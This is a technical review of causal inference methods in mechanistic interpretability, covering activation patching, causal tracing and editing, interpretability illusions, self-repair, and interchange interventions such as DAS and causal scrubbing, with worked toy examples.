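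An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence doesn't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but can be distinguished with a magnet. In the two-head example, "carries the name" and "switches the carrier on" belong to the same equivalence class as long as the researcher patches only between the clean and corrupted prompts. The "Tom" prompt separates them. "Chose the name" and "received the name from an earlier head" remain in the same class until someone tests A's inputs.

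Joshi and colleagues also use Pearl's *causal ladder*, which sorts questions into three rungs:

- Association: does the component's activation correlate with the output?
- Intervention: does changing the activation change the output?
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would the output have been different if the activation had been different?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't settle questions on the next. Probes give evidence of association, and patching gives evidence about interventions. On this view, patching head 9.6 in the IOI task supports the claim that intervening on the head changes the model's behaviour under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that 9.6 is the only mechanism, since there may be other routes to the answer, or that the result holds for every prompt of this kind. Joshi and colleagues place words such as "encodes" and "computes" on the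 counterfactual rung, which they say needs a model of how the variables interact and what stays fixed.

The ladder is less useful here than the idea of equivalence classes. For a language model, a researcher can answer the counterfactual question by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed. But doing this for every clean and corrupted pair would still give identical results for heads A and B. Separating them takes a better choice of intervention, the "Tom" patch, which is on the same rung as the others. Joshi and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing between evidence from too low a rung and evidence on the right rung that still fits several hypotheses.

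A causal effect found in one setting *transports* to another if it also holds there. Showing that it does requires an argument about how the two settings differ. Even a change of wording can matter. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for finding and editing facts in language models, used a patching method called causal tracing to find the layer responsible for the answer "Paris". It found layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only three prompts, but a claim based on the first, that the model keeps this fact in layer 16, would not hold for the other two.

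### How papers describe their evidence

Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state the assumptions that link their experiments to their causal claims, in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They chose ten well-known papers across four kinds of method, and one person coded them. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim assumed, and three more did so with caveats. One such score is the share of the model's performance that a circuit keeps when everything else is ablated. Only two papers clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

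In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and they counted 19 or 26 papers as substituting a validation score, depending on how they resolved disagreements. These figures are weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract rarely shows whether the paper has a section on assumptions. Agreement between the coders was also low, at 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ten full readings are more informative, but Lin and Liu picked those papers deliberately and don't claim that they represent the field.

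In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, or 47% after discounting conventional phrases such as "the circuit". A typical case was a patching result described with "encodes" or "performs". The study treated hedged claims as unhedged, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether the papers' findings are reliable.

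Stating assumptions would help, but the three that Lin and Liu list for activation patching aren't enough to infer a component's role from its relevance to a behaviour: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate normally dormant pathways, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. All three hold in the example with heads A and B if the behaviour of interest is the preference for "Mary" over "John", yet patching from the corrupted prompt still doesn't distinguish the heads. A claim about a head's role also has to assume that the rival roles would have given a different result.

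### Where facts are stored and where editing works

The best-known case of this gap involves factual knowledge. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the words naming a subject, such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". They restored clean activations at different layers and measured how far the right answer recovered. On average, restoring the activations of MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had a large effect at the last word of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this as a guide to where the model stores facts, and designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block to give the model a new answer.

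Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning one fact at a time, using 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J reproduces correctly. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with the ROME method, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

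ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6, which leaves little difference between facts for tracing to predict, so this test may not be informative on its own. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the editing task used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

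Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, so many layers could store a fact even if only some do. Tracing may therefore correctly locate the information even though it fails to predict where editing works. The mistake was to infer where a fact is stored, and where best to edit it, from the effect of restoring an activation.

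Later work shows that the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They took the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and searched for the most effective edit to them. It worked about as well as retraining across all the heads, but the best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often did too, so its success is weak evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness. Of 24 heads they edited one at a time, five matched the full retraining. Makelov and colleagues found a related problem with facts. Patching one direction in an MLP block could push GPT-2 XL from "Paris" towards "Rome", even though patching the whole block had no such effect. They also showed that ROME edits are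 approximately equivalent to patches of this kind.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that localisation can help with editing if researchers choose components by role. In their account of factual recall, some MLP blocks look up facts about the subject, and later components extract the fact needed to answer the prompt. They argue that methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to select the extraction components, so edits based on them leave the underlying fact in place. For athletes and their sports, they located the lookup stage by finding the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose sharply. They then edited the sports of chosen athletes, retrained the model on half of the original facts, and tested whether the other half came back. The model recovered up to 63% of the lost facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared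 with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

This is some evidence that knowing a component's role gives practical information that knowing its effect on the output doesn't. It doesn't prove that these blocks perform the lookup, since edits easily succeed in other places too. The relearning test was also informative for only one of the editing tasks, because in the others the original facts came back either too easily or hardly at all.

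Tracing and editing sometimes agree. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle MLP blocks at the last word of the subject. The most effective range of layers for editing overlapped with the traced range but didn't match it exactly, so they chose the layers to edit by testing them directly.

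### When it is enough to know that a component matters

Many practical goals don't require an account of what a component computes. Jones and Kording point out that engineers who use brain activity to control a prosthetic device don't need causal assumptions, since they only need a signal that predicts the intended movement. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar position from Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2025, that interpretability researchers should judge their work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Someone who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can add a vector to its activations and count how often it refuses. If the method works on the inputs that matter and does little damage elsewhere, it may not matter whether the vector represents a concept of harm or activates something else that does.

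Wang and Veitch's results support this view for *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. If random heads work as well as carefully chosen ones, steering may not require finding the components that normally produce the behaviour. Lin and Liu accept that researchers doing this kind of work don't need to state causal assumptions, as long as they describe their results without causal language.

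How much a researcher needs to know depends on the goal. In the example with two heads, turning B off is enough to stop the model from giving a name, even if the researcher doesn't know that B is a switch. Making the model say "Tom" requires A. Similarly, someone monitoring B's activation can tell that a name is coming, but not which one.

Monitoring also depends on the model continuing to use the same route. Wang and Veitch note that if changes in unrelated places can alter a behaviour, watching one place does not reliably monitor it. Joshi and colleagues object more broadly to judging methods only by practical success. They argue that a test supports conclusions beyond its own inputs only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Suppose a third head also switches A on, but only in longer prompts. A monitor on B would work perfectly on the short prompts used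 to test it but miss names in the longer ones.

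## When a patched run misrepresents the ordinary computation

A claim about a component's role is about the model as it ordinarily runs, but the evidence usually comes from runs that a researcher has altered. In the two-head example this made no difference, because heads A and B worked the same way whether or not they were patched. In a trained model, however, a patch can open a route to the answer that the model doesn't otherwise use, so a component appears to have a role it lacks. Later components can also compensate for a patch, so a component that contributes to the answer appears to have no role. Even when two patching results are both correct, they may not form the causal chain they seem to.

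### A pathway that only the patch activates

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activation space, since models seem to represent many features as directions. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, $h$ the activation in the run that receives the patch, and $h'$ the activation in the other run. The patch moves $h$ along $v$ until it matches $h'$ in that direction:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

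Patching along a direction $v$ can change the output only if the two activations differ along $v$ and something later responds to movement along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed in 2023 that a direction can have both properties without carrying the feature, because the properties can come from two unrelated parts of the direction. The *disconnected* part differs between the prompts, but nothing downstream responds to it. The *dormant* part would change the output if it moved, but it has about the same value on both prompts.

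The paper's example is a small network that copies a number $x$. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. The table shows a run on 1 with patches from a run on 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
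| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second equally, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third value. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value, and the patch spreads this difference over the first and second values. That raises the second value from 0 to 2 and the output from 1 to 5. In an unpatched run the second value is always 0, so the network never uses this route.

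Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The residual stream direction from the previous section, which carries the right name's position, came from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch produces a predicted output. They also ran DAS on the neurons of layer 8's MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed on new sentences, and how often the patch changed the answer. A share above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

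| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again exposes a dormant pathway. For an MLP block, linear algebra gives this part exactly. A matrix turns the block's 3,072 neuron activations into the 768 numbers it adds to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. For the stream, the connected part is an approximation based on what the name movers' queries respond to. Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Patching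 the whole component is a second check, and here it shows that the block does almost nothing to carry the position.

A misleading direction of this kind can exist without training, since Makelov and colleagues found one with a still stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They argue that such a direction probably exists in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They therefore recommend searching for directions in the stream itself, where no earlier component can bypass the patch.

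### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

The paper calls such results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the name and the check. They applied the check to the third hidden value of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching with only its connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the right direction.

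The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make the result worse, but the patch then gives exactly 5. The connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. This network's output depends on only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, so patching along it replaces everything that affects the output. The objection therefore still holds in a different form, because the check can't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in this example. This doesn't automatically carry over to GPT-2, where an MLP block can affect the stream in 768 dimensions and a patch along one of them leaves the rest unchanged.

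Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in the small network are arbitrary, since rotating its hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block's activations with the residual stream, so their argument assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. They also considered another explanation of the GPT-2 result, in which the block contains two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel out, and the patch disturbs only one. They think this is unlikely because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in block after block, and because the random weights gave the same result.

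The two papers also disagree about how much there is to explain. Wu and colleagues see the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any structure, and point out that a patch can halve the logit difference by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would reliably change the answer. A further objection is that, in their experiments on facts, they fitted each direction to a single pair. With so little data, DAS may find a direction that just makes the model return the desired answer. The experiment on names is less open to this objection because it used separate sentences for testing.

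The measurements are not in dispute. Wu and colleagues reproduced them in their reply, with 70% of answers matching the prediction for the stream and 4% for the MLP block. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. It remains open whether to call a direction like this an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues prefer, a fact about the network's geometry. Under either description, the successful patch doesn't show that the block ordinarily directs the name movers' attention. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still uses the case as its counterexample to inferring a mechanism from a successful edit.

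### Activations the model never produces

A dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. A patch can put the model into a state that no input would produce, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of its usual behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie inside a circle. Combining the first neuron's value at the circle's rightmost point with the second's at its top gives a point outside the circle, at $\sqrt{2}$ times the radius from the centre. They prove that patching individual neurons between enough pairs of points will eventually produce activations outside nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the neurons' axes. They also found that three common methods, including DAS, moved activations in trained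 models away from their natural distribution.

A patch can produce a false positive even when it looks sensible. In one constructed network, a positive score means class A. Inputs from class A activate the first or second of three hidden neurons, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes' activations to a class-B activation makes the score positive, as intended. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the whole score comes from the third neuron, which no unpatched input activates.

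The side effects may also appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has an additional value that represents the context. The patched network gives the intended answer, A, when this value is 0.7, but gives C when it is 0.9. No unpatched input in the example gives C at either value. A researcher who tested the patch only at 0.7 would conclude that it had done exactly what it should.

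Grant and colleagues regard some unnatural activations as harmless. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, replacing 5 with 2 can't affect the output, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. More generally, an unnatural change is harmless to a claim about the whole computation after a given layer if it leaves the result of that computation the same, though it may still matter to a claim about one step within it.

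The dormant pathway example is consistent with this. Changing only the disconnected part of the activation, which nothing responds to, was harmless there too, as the table for the small network shows. The false positive arose because the patch used a difference in the disconnected part to move the dormant part.

To detect such cases, Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far patched activations fall outside the natural range and repeating the patch in other contexts. One can also check whether the patch activates neurons that are normally silent, or whether its effect survives when the patched activation is moved back into the natural range. In their example the effect disappears, but this result needs careful interpretation because the corrected activation is the average of two class-A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as A. Grant and colleagues also added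 a penalty to DAS that kept its patches closer to natural activations in a seven-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that this only lowers the risk, and that they have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest further controls, such as edits of the same size that should have no effect and naturally occurring replacement values.

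### Later components that make up for the loss

Patching a whole attention head with its activation from another prompt avoids part of this problem, since the head produces that activation on some input. But the rest of the model is processing a different prompt, and the combination may not occur on any input. The model can also compensate for the change, which researchers call *self-repair*. The backup name movers were an early example, and the negative INT of the name movers is another sign.

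In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family completes factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through later layers. The other is the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the replacement did less damage than the direct effect suggests. One would expect it to do more, since it also deprives later layers of information.

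In the detailed examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer. Several later MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for this backup behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the right token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, from almost none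 to cases where the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect on a given token barely predicted the loss from ablation. An average repair rate would therefore be a poor way to correct a result on a particular prompt.

Part of the repair is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor, $S$, that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes only to the logits,

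$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then costs 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this kind of repair averages about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because the results are so noisy.

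Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP block, but that these neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

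A small loss from ablating a head supports a different conclusion about the head's role under each of these mechanisms. When a neuron normally cancels 0.7 of the head's contribution, the loss accurately measures the head's net effect but doesn't show the two larger operations that produce it. When a backup head takes over only in the ablated run, the loss understates what the first head ordinarily contributes. When the scaling factor changes, it can mask the head's contribution even though no other component has taken over the head's job.

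The basic check for self-repair is to compare the loss from ablation with the component's direct effect. If the direct effect is much larger, the researcher can freeze later components at their original activations, or freeze only the scaling factor, to find out where the compensation comes from. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which can change the scale so much that removing a helpful head raises the right token's logit. The comparison works only for components that affect the logits directly, so it can't reveal compensation for an early head that only supplies information to other heads.

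Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often work despite this repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after some repair. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, and on a narrow set of prompts the repair may be complete.

### Causes that hide one another

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates these false negatives to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment and break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this case *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

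Backup heads are a case of preemption, which a researcher can expose by ablating the known components and searching again. Overdetermination is harder to detect because there may be no known component to start from. Mueller describes two neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms, that both raise the activity of a third, which predicts country names. If either is enough to bring the third neuron close to its maximum, ablating just one has little effect, so neither will appear to matter on a narrow set of prompts where both are active.

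The remedy is to vary both the intervention and the data. Ablating components in groups can reveal redundant ones, but the number of groups grows too quickly to test them all. Mueller therefore recommends also activating a component in a run where it is normally inactive, much as denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate. More varied prompts also help. For example, a sentence about rivers should activate the geographical neuron but not the political one, so ablating the geographical neuron should have a visible effect.

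It is unclear how common the problem is. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption and general redundancy were well documented. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add, so each component still has a measurable effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues repeated the warning in 2026 that a model may use a feature even when ablation shows the feature to be dispensable.

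### Two links that do not make a chain

Even if a circuit diagram's arrows from A to B and from B to C are both correct, A may not affect C. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have survived without it.

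The boulder affects survival in two ways that cancel out: it threatens the hiker, and it prompts the hiker to duck. A network can do the same. Suppose that component B copies A, and the output is

$$C = B - A.$$

Raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B by 1 while holding A fixed raises C by 1. But raising A by 1 and letting B respond leaves C unchanged, because A also directly lowers C by 1, which cancels the increase through B.

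Even without a second route, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C through B. Suppose B's activation contains both a name and a position, A changes only the position, and C uses only the name. Patching A changes B, and patching all of B changes C, but A's effect on B doesn't change C. Attention heads write vectors with many dimensions, so two patching results can easily involve different parts of the same activation.

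Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together rule out both problems: A can give B every value that B can take, and every path from A to C passes through B. Neurons and attention heads rarely meet these conditions, because many other components also influence B and the residual stream carries information around it. The whole stream at a given layer comes closer to being a bottleneck, but it contains too much information to usefully explain any one step.

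To support a claim about a mediating path, a researcher has to test the whole path by changing A, letting only the resulting change in B continue, and measuring C. Path patching does this for one intermediate component. For a longer path, the change has to pass through each later link in turn. The researcher should also report the total effect of A on C alongside the path's effect. In the example $C = B - A$, the path through B has an effect of 1 and the total effect is 0. A researcher could correctly say that B passes on A's influence, but not that changing A would change the output.

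The opposite mistake is to discard every component that has no measurable effect on the final output. Mueller re-examined a circuit that other researchers had found in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature (a direction that an automatic method had extracted from the activations) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier components that explained how the model computes this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. These earlier features help explain how the model computes the layer-3 feature, but the original search, which measured only effects on the answer, had left them out. Mueller also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect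 the many citations in the test data more than the way the model continues a list, and suggests using more varied prompts to separate the two.

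## Testing a stated function by swapping intermediate values

The "Tom" prompt distinguished a head that carries a name from one that only activates the head that carries it, because the two roles would produce different answers. Researchers can test more detailed claims in the same way. They write an algorithm that would solve the task, state which component holds one of the algorithm's intermediate values, and swap that component's activation between two inputs. If the component has the stated role, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does when they swap that value in the algorithm.

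### A network that adds three numbers

A 2022 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog explains the method with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis about how it does so is that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then combines them:

$$S = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \text{output} = S + x_3.$$

Suppose a researcher also hypothesizes that a particular hidden component holds $S$. The test needs a *base* input, which receives the swap, and a *source* input, which supplies the new value. On the base [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes $S = 4$ and outputs 9. On the source [4, 5, 6], it computes $S = 9$ and outputs 15. Putting the source's $S$ into the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by saving the component's activation on the source and patching it into the run on the base. If the component holds $S$,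 the network should output 14.

Neither input has 14 as its own answer, so the patch can't have succeeded just by restoring one answer or destroying the other. Most of the obvious rival hypotheses predict a different number:

| What the component holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 14 |
| $x_1$ alone | 12 |
| $x_2$ alone | 11 |
| $x_3$ alone | 10 |
| $x_1 + x_3$ | 13 |
| $x_2 + x_3$ | 12 |
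| The total | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

Other hypotheses also predict 14. For example, the component might hold only the last digit of the partial sum, while another component holds the tens digit. Both partial sums here are below 10, so swapping only the last digit still gives 14. A source of [8, 7, 6] would distinguish the two hypotheses. Its partial sum is 15, so the original hypothesis predicts 15 + 5 = 20, but swapping only the last digit would give 5 + 5 = 10.

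The component might instead hold $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and leave the addition to a later layer. Swapping the whole component can't rule this out, because moving both numbers always has the same effect as moving their sum. To test this possibility, the researcher can look for a part of the component that holds $x_1$ alone. Swapping that part should give 12 when the source is [4, 5, 6] and 13 when it is [5, 4, 6]. If the component holds only the sum, its activation is identical for these two sources, so no swap can produce both results.

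A wrong output doesn't prove that the component lacks the value either. If the network keeps two copies of $S$ and averages them, swapping one copy gives 6.5 + 5 = 11.5, even though that copy holds $S$, as hypothesized.

One pair of inputs is never enough, so researchers repeat the swap many times and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

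If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. A network can answer every question correctly and still have a low IIA if it solves the task in a different way from the stated function.

The score also needs a baseline. In a task with two possible answers, many swaps leave the predicted answer unchanged, and a component that has no effect on the answer passes all of those. If half of the swaps are like this, such a component scores 50%.

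### Causal abstraction, and mediation as its simplest case

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory behind these tests. An *alignment* assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm, with a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. It may leave some neurons out. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if translation and intervention can happen in either order:

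$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } i) = \text{algorithm after intervention } \omega(i).$$

Here $\tau$ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ maps an intervention on neurons to an intervention on those variables. IIA is a looser, graded version of this condition, since it compares only the final outputs.

The main example is a *hierarchical equality* task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. The answer is "false" for both the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), since exactly one pair matches in each. But if the source's result for the first pair replaces the base's, neither pair counts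 as matching, and the answer becomes "true".

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 choices of a base and one source and 531,441 choices of a base and two sources. The network matched the algorithm in every case. Checking every case is possible only because there are so few inputs.

Ordinary mediation analysis fits the same theory, and its algorithm is a three-variable chain from input to mediator to output. If a set of neurons completely mediates an effect, so that the indirect effect equals the total effect, this chain describes the network correctly. But the middle variable's values are just the activations, so the chain contains no claim about what they mean. Ablation also fits a three-variable model, in which one variable records only whether the researcher has erased the information.

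A longer algorithm also predicts how the component's effect should depend on the rest of the network. Suppose that both pairs match in the clean input, neither matches in the corrupted input, and the output measure is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The answer is "true" for both inputs, so the total effect is 0. Let the component hold the result for the first pair. Noising it turns "true" into "false", so its NIE is 1. Denoising it also turns "true" into "false", so its PIE is −1 and its INT is 2. The algorithm predicts all of these values from the component's single role of recording whether the first pair matches, whereas from the values alone the component would seem to support "true" in one run and oppose it in the other.

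### Learning where a variable is

A network may spread a variable across several neurons. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first input should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. Swapping the first neuron gives an output of 0, because it moves a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the predicted 1.

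*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which found the IOI directions in the previous section, learns such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. The researcher first chooses the algorithm, the layer, and how many coordinates the variable may occupy. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and save the layer's activations, $h$ and $h'$.
2. Rotate both with a matrix $Q$, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
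3. Finish the run on the base from the patched activation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $Q$ to reduce the difference.

If $m$ is a list with a 1 for each swapped coordinate and a 0 for every other, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = Q^\top\big[m \odot Qh' + (1-m) \odot Qh\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With one swapped coordinate, this is the same as patching a single direction. Training changes only $Q$ and leaves the network's own weights alone. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

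### Swaps that should change nothing

Chan and colleagues proposed a different test, *causal scrubbing*, in 2022. It also starts from an algorithm matched to parts of a network, but it makes changes that should not affect the answer if the hypothesis is correct. In the addition example, the component that holds $S$ should respond the same way to any two numbers that add up to 4. The researcher can therefore replace its inputs on [1, 3, 5] with those from [2, 2, 8], and the network should still output 9. The part that holds $x_3$ can receive its inputs from [7, 9, 5]. Everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis receives values from random inputs.

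Causal scrubbing makes these replacements throughout the network, working back from the output, and measures how much of the original performance remains. If the network also relies on a component that the hypothesis leaves out, scrambling that component should reduce performance. A test that swaps only the $S$ component could miss this reliance, because everything else continues to work normally.

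Causal scrubbing never gives $S$ a new value, so it doesn't test whether changing $S$ from 4 to 9 would change the output from 9 to 14. Geiger and colleagues note that it uses the algorithm only to choose inputs that share a value and never intervenes on the algorithm, so in their framework it reduces to the same three-variable model as ablation. Causal scrubbing is a useful check on whether a hypothesis has left something out, but interchange interventions are better evidence of what a particular value does.

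### When the wrong algorithm passes

The main worry about interchange interventions is that the alignment may do the work that researchers credit to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the alignment can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

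- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough function can recover the input from the activation. It can then calculate the value that the algorithm would have computed and output a patched activation that leads to the predicted answer, even if the network never computed that value.

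The theorem establishes only that such a function exists, not that anyone could find it with limited data. The paper therefore also tests flexible alignments trained using reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the last of three layers than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the equality results are no longer available there. With a flexible alignment, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it also exceeded 80% in a network with random weights.

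The next experiment used IOI sentences and the Pythia language models. The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second person named at the start, then outputs the other person's name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. The flexible alignment reached 100% IIA even in randomly initialised models of every size. An untrained model has no mechanism for finding the indirect object, so the alignment itself must have learned to produce the right names.

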